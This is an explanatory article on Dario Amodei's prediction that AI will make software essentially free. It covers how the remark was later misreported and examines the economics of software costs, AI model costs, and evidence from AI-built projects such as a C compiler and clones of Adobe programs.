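# Amodei's prediction that AI will make software essentially free

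## What Amodei said, and when

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that software would become cheap, "maybe essentially free". He added that a company may no longer need millions of users to recover what it spends on building a program. Emma Tucker, editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal, was interviewing him before an audience at Journal House, the newspaper's venue in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum. Early accounts of the interview did not mention the remark. It became news four months later, when a video circulated and several outlets mistook the remark for a new prediction.

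Amodei has a stake in the subject. He studied neuroscience, worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five others (Bloomberg, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, 2026). The company makes the Claude models and earns most of its money from businesses. One of its main products, Claude Code, is a coding agent, an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a booking page, and writes, runs and corrects the code over many steps. AI companies bill for this work by the token, the unit of text their models read and write, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one.

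Coding agents also made vibe coding practical. Vibe coding means making a program by describing it to an AI, with little or no reading of the code. For example, a shopkeeper might ask for a stock list and check only whether it works. Coding agents and vibe coding might both disrupt the software as a service (SaaS) business, in which a company runs its software and rents it to customers over the internet, usually for a monthly fee per user. Most companies now get their payroll and sales-tracking systems this way.

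### The passage in order

The full wording is in Chiang's transcript in *Read With Me*. Tucker first asked whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei answered "No" and then explained at more length. His main point was that AI could bring the whole economy very fast growth together with very high unemployment and inequality. He said that growth of 5 or 10 percent a year had never occurred alongside 10 percent unemployment, but that the combination was logically possible. He used AI coding as an illustration, calling it a "microcosm" of that world.

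Amodei first cited some engineering leads at Anthropic who had told him "I don't write any code anymore." They had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's latest model, write the code, and they edited it. His second example was Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. He said Anthropic had built it in a week and a half, almost entirely with Opus, though later in the interview he said it took about two weeks. Both examples come from the company that makes the tool, where one would expect the effect to show first. A week after the interview, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote about 20 to 40 percent of the code at most other businesses.

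Amodei added that software engineers would still have a job even if they did only 10 percent of the work, or they could move "a level up". But "that's not going to last forever", he said, because the models would do more and more.

Amodei then said, in lines that people later quoted, that software "is going to become cheap", "maybe essentially free". He said the premise that its maker has to spread the cost of building it across millions of users "may start to be false". For example, it might cost "a few cents" to ask for an app that let the people in that meeting talk to each other. The few cents would pay for tokens, the person asking would be vibe coding, and the app wouldn't need other customers to cover its cost. He said software might become "very flexible and recyclable".

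Amodei immediately warned that "whole jobs", and whole careers that people had built over decades, "may not be present". He thought society could adjust, but he saw no awareness of what was coming or how big it would be.

Amodei said without qualification that software will become cheap, but he hedged other parts of the prediction. He put "maybe" before "essentially free" and "may start to be" before the end of amortization. He said the app "might" cost a few cents and the careers "may" go. He gave no date for any of this. The only forecast in the interview with a time attached was about politics. He told Tucker that within a year or two everyone would accept that government has to help share out the gains.

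Amodei returned to cheap software a few minutes later, when Tucker asked how society might adapt. He asked what the moats are "when software becomes cheap" and the rest of knowledge work follows. A moat is an advantage that stops competitors or customers from replacing a company's product, and for many software firms much of that advantage has been the difficulty of writing the product. His own answer was "We don't know." He said nobody had quite asked the question before, and he expected "a huge scramble" among companies.

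In the interview, Amodei also described people with no technical background, inside and outside Anthropic, who were "wrestling with the command line" to use Claude Code. He took this as a sign of unmet demand, and Anthropic built Cowork to meet it. The demand he described was real enough, but it was mostly for help with organizing to-do lists, planning projects and summarizing information. People who want an agent for these tasks may not want to make and keep their own apps.

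### How a January remark became news in May

The interview took place on Tuesday, 20 January 2026. By that afternoon, readers were arguing about a press report of it under Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026). The excerpt on Slashdot covered growth, unemployment, the role of government, and a "nightmare" in which some 10 million people, most of them in Silicon Valley, break away economically from everyone else. It included Amodei's complaint about the lack of awareness but left out the passage about software that came just before it in the interview. The journalist Alex Heath, who was in the room, was more interested in a dig at OpenAI over advertising. His report for Sources, *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, places the interview on the Wednesday, apparently by mistake.

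The video circulated again on 16 May. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO访谈* (2026), published in Chinese the next day, called it Amodei's "latest" interview but noted in brackets that the conversation dated from January. Other outlets were less careful about the date. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, wrote that Amodei had "a more foreboding forecast" a year after his warning about a jobs crisis, and gave no date for the interview. Ziyauddin (2026), writing for the Indian outlet NewsX on 19 May, mentioned Davos but wrote that Amodei had "now" turned his attention from white-collar workers to the people who build software.

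Retellings made Amodei's prediction more definite. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns software jobs and careers built over decades* (2026) dropped his "maybe" and reported that software is going to become "essentially free". It also has Amodei saying that the cost of a working program is shrinking from months and millions of dollars to hours and pennies. He said nothing like this to Tucker; the phrase appears in Mint as the newspaper's own explanation of his point. Ziyauddin added a deadline, the "next few years", and a "price floor of essentially zero". Ziyauddin also described the meeting app as "thrown away" after one use, whereas Amodei had called such software recyclable.

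The Chinese version went furthest. Its original headline said that software was entering an age of being free, and the summary on Huxiu said that Claude Opus already did 90 percent of software development on its own. Amodei had been speaking hypothetically, not reporting a measurement of the model, when he said that engineers would still have a job "even if" they did only 10 percent of the work.

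The mistake over the date matters because it puts his views in the wrong order. By 16 May he had already said milder things in public. On 5 May, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry in New York, he said that AI is making software development cheaper and that this will cause the software industry to grow overall, Dastin and Li reported for Reuters. He did not know what would happen to today's SaaS companies as a group. Those that confronted AI directly could do better than ever, and others might "completely go bust". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges*, he added that the amount of software will rise because it costs less to produce, whoever produces it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, observed that he was also gentler about employment that day.

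Amodei made one loose remark about free software in January and spoke more fully about the industry in the spring. But these statements were published out of order, so someone following the news would have seen him reassure the software industry on 5 May, predict free software on 16 May and reassure the industry again in June. Bloomberg released the last of these statements in June, but a photograph from the taping, which Egypt Independent carried, is dated 30 April.

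### A larger industry of cheaper programs

That Bloomberg interview has Amodei's fullest account of how cheap code would affect the people who sell it. Emily Chang asked him how much traditional software AI would replace, and how fast. She had in mind the sell-off earlier in the year, when software shares lost $285 billion after Anthropic extended Cowork. In the long version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he first said that no one knows, since anyone who did could make a fortune in the stock market. He expected the ability to write complex software to stop protecting companies, while some of their other advantages would last. He guessed that the software industry "gets larger, not smaller", although "there will be some big losers". He said this depends on what one counts as SaaS.

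Chang asked him to explain, and he said the pie is growing. If what is possible with AI grows tenfold, he said, an existing industry can easily grow by half and still fall behind. He offered the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. In that example, the industry would be larger but have only 15 percent of its former share of the total. Bloomberg's shorter programme, released a week earlier, reduced the guess to "not smaller" and left out both the numbers and the condition about SaaS.

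The software industry's revenue is the average price of a program times the number sold, so it could grow even if software became nearly free. If the average price fell to a tenth of what it was, customers would have to buy 15 times as many programs for revenue to grow by half. If it fell to a hundredth, they would have to buy 150 times as many. Neither increase is absurd if people could order a program for a single meeting. At a price of exactly zero, though, an industry that relied on selling programs would have no revenue, however many programs people used.

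The two statements are easiest to reconcile if "free" in January referred to the cost of making a program, not the price a customer pays for it. The sentence about amortization supports this reading, because amortization concerns the maker's costs. A SaaS customer also pays for someone to run the program, keep it secure and answer the phone, and cheaper coding does not make those services free. The statements are also easier to reconcile if the industry includes new companies, and perhaps the AI companies themselves, because it can then grow while many of today's firms shrink.

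Amodei's statements don't contradict each other, and there is little sign that he changed his mind. He was answering different questions, since Tucker had asked about society's readiness and Chang asked about an industry. Lichtenberg suspects that the political damage from gloomy forecasts may partly explain Amodei's milder tone on jobs. The same could be true of software, since Anthropic sells to software companies as well as threatening them. But the spring statements were not very reassuring, because an industry can grow while a particular SaaS firm or programmer does badly.

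### The argument in five steps

Amodei's remark and most of the commentary on it rest on a chain of reasoning that comes partly from him and partly from other people. He never set it out in full.

1. *Making a program becomes cheap.* Amodei stated this outright, and it is the only part of the January passage that he did not hedge.
2. *A program then needs fewer users to justify it.* This is his point about amortization, and he said only that the old premise "may start to be" false.
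3. *People and companies make their own programs.* He gave one example, the app for a meeting. He did not say that companies would cancel the software they rent and write replacements. Ziyauddin generalized from the example to custom apps for any task or person, which users would make, use and delete.
4. *Software prices fall.* "Cheap" and "free" are words about prices, but Amodei was talking about the cost of building, and he made no forecast in January of what SaaS companies would charge. The "price floor" is Ziyauddin's phrase.
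5. *Programming careers shrink.* Amodei said that whole careers "may not be present". He had just been speaking of software engineers, though he did not name them in that sentence, and he said neither how many jobs would go nor when.

The steps do not all depend on one another. In the January passage, careers disappear because the models take over the work, not because prices fall. Programmers could lose their jobs while companies kept paying for SaaS as before. Software could also become very cheap and still keep programmers busy, if demand for it grew enough.

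## Why software has been sold to many users

Amodei's remark about amortization depends on the distinction between fixed and marginal costs. A program's fixed cost is the cost of making the first working copy, however many people then use it. Its marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user, which for rented software is mostly computing time and customer support.

### Expensive to write, cheap to copy

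Software has usually had a large fixed cost and a marginal cost close to zero. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), the economist Hal Varian called this the baseline case for information goods, which also include books, films and newspapers. Few physical products have costs like these, because a factory eventually runs out of capacity. Varian gave computer chips as an exception, since a plant could cost several billion dollars and each additional chip only a few dollars. In *Information Rules*, Varian and Carl Shapiro call the fixed costs "first-copy costs". Most of these are sunk, meaning that the maker can't recover them by abandoning the product.

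Copying software was almost free long before AI could write code, and some companies already gave programs away. Sun Microsystems offered StarOffice, a rival to Microsoft Office, for free because it thought nothing less drastic would make headway against Microsoft, and Microsoft gave away its Internet Explorer browser. Both companies still had to pay for developing the first copy out of other income. Amodei claims that the first copy is becoming cheap too.

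He used "amortize" in the economic sense of spreading that cost over users, whereas accountants use it for spreading a cost over time. For example, a company that has recorded $2 million of development cost as an asset and expects to sell the program for five years might charge $400,000 against its profits each year. According to the accounting firm PwC, US rules for software made to be sold require the company to check the remaining cost at each balance sheet date. If that cost is more than the revenue the company still expects, minus what it will spend on finishing, maintaining and supporting the program, it must write off the difference. Cheap coding could lead to such write-offs if competitors' copies reduced the expected revenue, but that is a separate matter from how many users a new program needs.

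### The break-even number of users

Suppose a program costs F to make, each user pays p, and each user costs c to serve. With N users, the cost per user is:

average cost = F/N + c

The first term shrinks as more people use the program, and the second stays the same. The maker takes in pN and spends F + cN. The two are equal when the number of users is:

N* = F/(p − c)

If the fixed cost, F, is $2 million and the maker earns $50 per user above marginal cost, it needs 40,000 users to break even. If F falls to $20,000, it needs 400. If F falls to $50, one user is enough, and that can be the maker.

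Amodei spoke of "millions of users", which is more than most programs have ever needed. A program that earns $50 per user would need a million users only if it cost $50 million to develop. His figure fits consumer apps that earn a dollar or two per user from advertising. Some programs have always had a single customer, such as a bank that commissions its own trading system, because that customer is willing to pay the whole development cost, F.

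The formula also leaves out the cost of finding customers. Martin Alderson (2026), in *The great software IP writedown*, reports that building software has become ten times quicker, while selling it to other businesses is mostly as slow as it always was. Suppose the maker spends $30 of each $50 on winning the customer. The break-even numbers then rise by a factor of two and a half:

| Cost of the first copy | Users needed at $50 each | Users needed at $20 each |
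|---|---|---|
| $2,000,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| $20,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| $50 | 1 | 3 |

People who make a program for themselves don't have to persuade anyone else to use it, so cheap code helps them more than it helps a small company that sells programs.

Alderson argues that most small SaaS companies are not monopolies, so their high margins must come from a shortage of people who can build software. High gross margins have a simpler explanation. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and it leaves out most of the cost of writing the program, so a company with a large F and a small c needs a high gross margin to survive. But Alderson says that many of these companies also have high net margins, and his explanation for those is plausible, since a shortage of programmers makes F large for any newcomer.

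Some programs need many users because of the network effect, which Varian calls demand-side economies of scale. A product becomes more useful as more people have it. Someone choosing a word processor does well to pick the most popular one, because it makes exchanging files and finding help easier. This effect doesn't depend on F, so cheaper coding doesn't change it. Amodei's meeting app can do without many users only because everyone who needs to use it is in the same room.

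### What a standard product costs its users

A maker that needs 40,000 users has to write for all of them, so each gets features that somebody else wanted. Extra features cost the seller almost nothing per user and can raise revenue. In one of Varian's examples, Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah would pay the reverse. A seller who charges everyone the same price does best by asking $100 for each program, which brings in $400. If the seller offers the two only as a pair, it can charge $220 and bring in $440. If the programs cost $420 to write, the seller would lose money selling them separately and make money selling the pair.

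Software may also lack a feature because too few customers want it to justify the work, or because the seller left it out on purpose. Varian describes sellers who make the cheap version of a product worse so that people who would pay for the full version don't buy the cheap one instead. Yahoo, for instance, showed share prices free after a twenty-minute delay and charged $9.95 a month for live ones.

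Users then change how they work to suit the program. A clinic that sees patients in pairs might have to enter every visit twice because its booking system allows only one name per appointment. For large companies, the adjustment can cost far more than the software. Varian cites a study of enterprise resource planning systems, which run a company's accounts, stock and orders. Installing one cost eleven times its purchase price, because of consultants, retraining and new infrastructure. Poor fit doesn't explain all of this cost, since a company would also have to train people to use software built for it.

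### Fixed costs and variety

People put up with standard products because a separate program for each group of users would have cost too much. In 1977, the economists Dixit and Stiglitz described this trade-off as "quantity versus diversity" in their classic paper, *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*. Making a few products in large quantities saves resources but leaves people with less choice. Michael Spence had recently published a similar model with much the same results.

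Dixit and Stiglitz assume that every product has the same fixed cost a and the same constant marginal cost c. Consumers like variety, either because each person wants several products or because different people want different ones. The second case is closer to software. Companies enter the market until the next one would make a loss, so the last to enter just breaks even. If it sells a quantity x at price p, then (p − c)x = a, which is the break-even formula rearranged.

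In their main case each company sets its price at c/ρ. Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily buyers accept one product in place of another, with 1 meaning that they see no difference. If buyers spend a constant total S on the whole group of products, it follows that the number of products is:

n = S(1 − ρ)/a

If total spending stays the same and the fixed cost falls to a hundredth of what it was, there will be a hundred times as many products, each selling a hundredth as much. If total spending varies, the number of products still rises under the conditions that Dixit and Stiglitz think realistic, but not in exact proportion.

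In this model, the price does not depend on the fixed cost. If the first copy of a program costs less to make, people get more programs to choose from, at the same price as before. This is a reason not to assume that prices must fall just because programs cost less to make, though only evidence can show what has actually happened to prices. The model can't apply exactly to software, because if c were zero, the price would be zero too, and no company could recover its fixed cost.

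Dixit and Stiglitz also asked whether markets offer enough variety. A product is worth making if its total value to users exceeds its total cost, but the seller collects only what users pay. Suppose a program costs $2 million to write. After subtracting the marginal cost of each copy, it is worth $150 each to 10,000 people and $60 each to another 20,000, or $2.7 million in total. Charging everyone $150 above marginal cost would bring in $1.5 million, and charging everyone $60 above it would bring in $1.8 million, so nobody writes the program. If it cost $200,000 to write, either price would be profitable.

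Dixit and Stiglitz found that in their main case the market supplied fewer products than the ideal number, although many economists had supposed that markets of this kind produce too much variety. If the same is true of software, cheap coding should lead developers to make programs that were already worth making. The argument depends on users caring about the differences between programs. If developers make a thousand nearly identical to-do lists, they pay the fixed cost a thousand times and give users very little extra choice.

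Something similar happened earlier in publishing. Page layout used to require experts, but Varian wrote that by 2001 anyone with a $1,000 computer could do a reasonably professional job. A great many new magazines appeared. Larger publishers later bought many of them, because size still had other advantages.

### When to make your own

Someone who needs a program can compare two options. Making your own is the better choice if:

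value of your own − cost of making and keeping it > value of the standard product − its price

Suppose a standard booking system is worth $1,000 a year to a hairdresser and costs $600, which leaves a gain of $400. A program designed for the salon would be worth $1,200 in its first year and cost $50 to make. The hairdresser would gain more from the custom program if maintaining it cost less than $750 that year. Because the program costs so little to make, the decision depends mostly on the cost of maintenance.

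The seller can also respond by cutting its price. Its development costs are sunk, so it is better off keeping a customer at any price above marginal cost than losing them. If it cut the price of the booking system to $100, the hairdresser's gain from the system would rise to $900, and the homemade program would be the better choice only if its upkeep stayed below $250.

Copying a program is also still cheaper than making it again, even when making it costs only $50. If 40,000 people each made their own, they would spend $2 million in total, as much as the expensive program in the first example cost. If one of them made it and the others copied it, they would spend little more than $50 in total. So the main reason for everyone to make their own would have to be that people need different things and will get more value from a program that suits them.

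That case is easiest to make where no standard product exists. Chris Ford, chief architect at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that when a project took ten people six months, a company had to be very sure it was worth doing, and many ideas were never built. He now sees teams asking coding agents to build apps for processes they used to run from a spreadsheet. Such an app only has to be better than the spreadsheet, so it can be worth $50 without being very good.

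### The fixed cost of the AI model

The AI model that writes the $50 program is itself software, and it has an enormous fixed cost. AI companies have more than a billion users in total, and they need those users to cover that cost.

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. That estimate covers several models being developed at once and excludes researchers' salaries.

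Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion. For each dollar that customers paid, it spent about 15 cents on serving them and at least 36 cents on computing for research, training and internal use. If the app for Amodei's meeting took five cents' worth of tokens, less than one cent would pay for running the model, and nearly two cents would go towards this other computing. Even if each app has only one user, Anthropic needs many customers to share the cost of developing its models, as software companies have needed many users to share the cost of developing a program.

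Amodei was talking about "a piece of software you build", so the large fixed cost of developing an AI model doesn't refute him. Programs have long depended on things with large fixed costs, such as chips and operating systems. The AI model differs from these because it takes over the writing of the code, which each software maker used to pay for separately. Thousands of software makers can now avoid that moderate fixed cost because a few AI companies bear a very large one.

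Customers have only recently begun to cover that cost. In 2025, Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). OpenAI reportedly had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs that year, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors made up the difference, hoping that later users would repay them. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

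The cost is also spread very unevenly, so someone who makes an app for a few cents is using a model that large companies have mostly paid for. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 of them spend $10 million or more. Together, those 250 spend at least $2.5 billion a year.

Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Some of that capacity will serve customers, so it isn't all fixed cost. So far, the price per task has fallen as spending rose. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. If demand fell short, the company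 might have to raise its prices. That would matter a lot to a business that runs coding agents all day, but a five-cent app would cost only 15 cents if prices tripled.

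## What it costs to make a program with AI

The first step in the argument is that F, the cost of the first working copy, is falling towards zero. Writing code is only part of F. Someone also has to find out what users need, decide what to build, test the program, and release it in a form that strangers can install. For example, a salon's booking page may look finished once it accepts a booking, but it isn't yet a working program if two customers who press the button at the same moment both get the three o'clock appointment.

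Coding agents took over writing code first. How far the cost of making a program falls depends on how much of the remaining work they can do and on the price of their tokens.

### Three projects that AI mostly wrote

Amodei's own example was Claude Cowork, which took a week and a half to build. In Chiang's transcript, he doesn't say how many people worked on it, how many tokens they used or how they tested it. Claude Code already had what was probably the hardest part, an agent that can carry out a long task on someone's computer. Anthropic also knew what to build because it had seen what non-programmers wanted from Claude Code.

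If five engineers each cost $5,000 a week and spent two weeks on Cowork, F would be $50,000 plus the cost of tokens. That is very little for a large company's product, but a million times the five cents that Amodei's meeting app might cost.

The best-documented case is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the C language from scratch. He wanted to see where the model would fail.

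Each agent started a new task whenever it finished one. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and merged their changes into a shared copy. No agent was in charge, so an agent claimed a task by writing a text file naming it, and the others had to pick something else. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites.

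$20,000 would pay for about five weeks of work by an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, and few people, if any, could write a compiler of that size in that time. Carlini says the bill was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself.

The $20,000 doesn't include his time, most of which went into the tests. He looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to check the results, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built an automatic check that prevented this. The bill also doesn't include his attempts with earlier Claude models, which had failed to produce a compiler that could handle large projects.

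Carlini could also compare Claude's compiler with a finished one, which a team making a new kind of program could not do. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, a free compiler that programmers have been improving since the 1980s, to compile most of the kernel, and compiled a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve those files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

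Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls building a compiler a "rite of passage" in computer science, and Claude's training data probably included many student compilers and textbooks on how to write them. The agents had no internet access while they worked, but they could draw on what Claude had learned in training.

Claude's compiler can't fully replace GCC. The code it produces runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so GCC compiles the code for that stage instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly couldn't, because the repairs broke other things. Buying more tokens for the same model therefore wouldn't have been enough to finish the compiler. The remaining work needed a skilled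 person or a better model.

ArtCraft's copies of well-known programs are closer to what software companies sell. Brandon Thomas, an engineer with 15 years' experience, and his team used Claude Opus 5.5 to write free versions of Adobe's products. The first code for PhotoCraft, the Photoshop copy, went online on 30 September 2026, according to Playtech's *PhotoCraft, alternativa gratuită la Photoshop* (2026). Leong (2026) reported in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* that Thomas had released copies of seven Adobe programs by 8 October. By late November ArtCraft had 17 programs, including copies of Acrobat and Figma.

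The cost of the seven programs is unclear. Thomas told Reddit users that the work was "fully funded", and he says a paid AI image and video product helps support it. But a small team could hardly have written them by hand before 8 October, so the code must have cost a small part of what Adobe once paid.

PhotoCraft's developers rate it at roughly 76 percent for breadth of features and 46 percent for professional readiness, according to Neely's *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (2026). Digital Trends' *The Adobe clones are real* (2026) found a similar gap for FilmCraft, a copy of the video editor Premiere Pro, which covers about 87 percent of the feature checklist but is only 50 to 60 percent ready for real projects. PhotoCraft's developers explain that connecting a menu item to a command does not show that the command works correctly.

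In Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* (2026), the reviewer could do almost everything he needed in PhotoCraft and already knew where to find the tools, since the menus nearly match Photoshop's. But he couldn't open Photoshop's own files, and other users reported that the program had deleted images. In Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* (2026), the reviewer tried to select a cat in LightCraft, the copy of Lightroom, and seemed to get a round mask instead. Lightroom selected the cat at once. A developer can copy a menu item in minutes, but not the trained AI models that Adobe's selection tools use. PhotoCraft's selection tools, according to Playtech, look for edges and contrast instead.

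The last part of the work may be the most expensive, as it was with the compiler, so a rating of 46 percent doesn't mean that nearly half of the cost has been paid. In October Thomas promised that within a month his versions would do everything Adobe's programs do, although he also called them "super early alpha" on Hacker News. In November he put the rating at just over 60 percent. Some of the fixes in between, such as protecting a user's existing file when something interrupts a save, wouldn't appear on any feature list.

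ArtCraft's team also had Photoshop to copy. Adobe had already decided which tools a photo editor should have, where they should go and what each should do, and it had decades of customers to learn from. The team worked from public specifications and by observing how Photoshop behaves. This saved much of the design work, and the team could test the copy by checking whether it did what Photoshop does. Copying adds legal costs if it leads to a lawsuit. Adobe's terms forbid reverse engineering, and Leong notes that the company holds thousands of patents.

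Alderson's comparison with GIMP, a free photo editor that people have worked on for thirty years, partly addresses this problem. He thinks PhotoCraft arguably has more features already. GIMP's developers could also look at Photoshop, so having an original to copy can't explain the whole difference. But he compares only features, and GIMP is also a program that people rely on. Alderson himself assumes the ArtCraft copies are less stable than the originals, and he doesn't think agents can yet come up with a good product to build a business on.

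Willison (2026), in a post also called *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights part of Lattner's review. Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, thinks AI coding automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship more important. He also expects AI to take over the rewriting and translation of existing programs, which is a large category of engineering work. The compiler and the Adobe copies are close to that category, so they are better evidence of what it costs to remake a program than of what it costs to invent one.

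### How often agents finish a task

People tend to publish the projects that worked, so a company's records of everyday tasks, which include the failures, are more useful for estimating costs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives such figures for the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

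The success rate depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 percent of those that involved starting the training, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Serving code is the closest of the three to ordinary commercial software, since it has to be fast and reliable for many users at once.

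Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise. This caveat matters little for cost, because if staff have learned which jobs an agent does well, the company saves money whether or not the model has improved. But people can learn this only once, so the caveat does matter for projecting the trend forward.

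A success rate of 46 percent cuts the cost by much less than 46 percent. Suppose a person would need h dollars' worth of time to do a task. Trying an agent first costs a dollars in tokens and checking, and it succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the person does the whole task anyway. The expected cost is:

a + (1 − q)h

If a three-hour task costs $300 by hand, and trying an AI agent first costs $20 in tokens and $50 for half an hour of checking, the expected cost at a 46 percent success rate is $232, a saving of less than a quarter. This assumes that a person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. At a 79 percent success rate the expected cost falls to $133, and at 25 percent it is $295, which is hardly worth the trouble. Trying the agent saves money only if its success rate is greater than the cost of a trial divided by the cost of doing the task by hand, or about 23 percent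 in this example.

The formula overestimates the cost of failure, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful and a person can rescue a task by stepping in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, earlier in the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The formula also leaves out some costs by assuming that half an hour of checking finds every failure. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

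Older evidence suggested that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools they used are long out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no gain. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because many developers now refused to do some tasks without AI, so the comparison left those tasks out.

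The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In a poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These researchers know the alternatives well, but their preference doesn't measure how much more work they finish with the model. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August. But computing power became more plentiful over the same period, and a researcher can run more experiments without learning more from them.

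### The AI bill

The price of a given level of ability is falling, as the 40 percent cut with Opus 5.5 showed. Yet the amounts that heavy users spend are rising very quickly:

| Daily use per OpenAI researcher, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

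The August figures come from an earlier report by OpenAI (2026), and the September figures come from TechRadar. The median researcher's use roughly quadrupled in about two months.

Part of the explanation is that people run more agents. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and that at peak times two-thirds of them had four or more agents working at once. Agents also read far more than they write. Carlini's agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote, because each session began with no memory of the last and the agent had to reread the notes, code and test results.

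Buyers also prefer the newest models, even when older ones are cheaper. In Carlini's project, for example, Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could handle a large program, so the price of its tokens didn't matter for his purpose.

At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an outside company would. If its programmers cost $200,000 a year each, this level of use would raise the cost per programmer to $800,000, and each would have to get four times as much done before the company saved anything. Some may well do so. OpenAI's researchers, asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, gave a median answer of 40 percent of their team's headcount. But few companies need to use AI as heavily as a laboratory that is trying to automate its own research.

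Carlini's bill works out at about $10 per session, or 20 cents per line of code. At the rate per line, an app of 1,000 lines would cost $200, but that is surely too high, because agents writing a small program don't have to reread a large one over and over. A more reasonable guess is one to three sessions, or $10 to $30. If the person who wants the app spends two hours describing it and trying it out, and values that time at $50 an hour, the total is $110 to $130, including $100 for the person's time.

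Amodei's "few cents" would buy much less than a session. Carlini paid an average of about $9 per million tokens, so five cents would have bought roughly 5,000 tokens, including those the model reads. That is enough for a model to write a simple chat page in one go, but not for an agent to test and correct its work. If the cost per task fell by 40 percent with every new model, a $10 session would cost about five cents after ten or eleven models. For someone making an app at home, though, saving a quarter of an hour of testing is worth more than the difference between $10 and five cents.

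### Amdahl's law

Once code is cheap, the rest of the work determines what a program costs. The size of this effect follows from Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 was considering how far extra processors could speed up a calculation. Extra processors don't help with the parts of a calculation that have to happen one after another. Carlini ran into almost the same problem when his 16 agents got no further with the Linux kernel than one would have.

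The same reasoning applies to money. Let coding be a share s of the fixed cost F, and let it become k times cheaper while everything else stays the same. The other work still costs (1 − s)F, and coding now costs sF/k, so:

new cost = F × [(1 − s) + s/k]

However large k becomes, the new cost can't fall below (1 − s)F.

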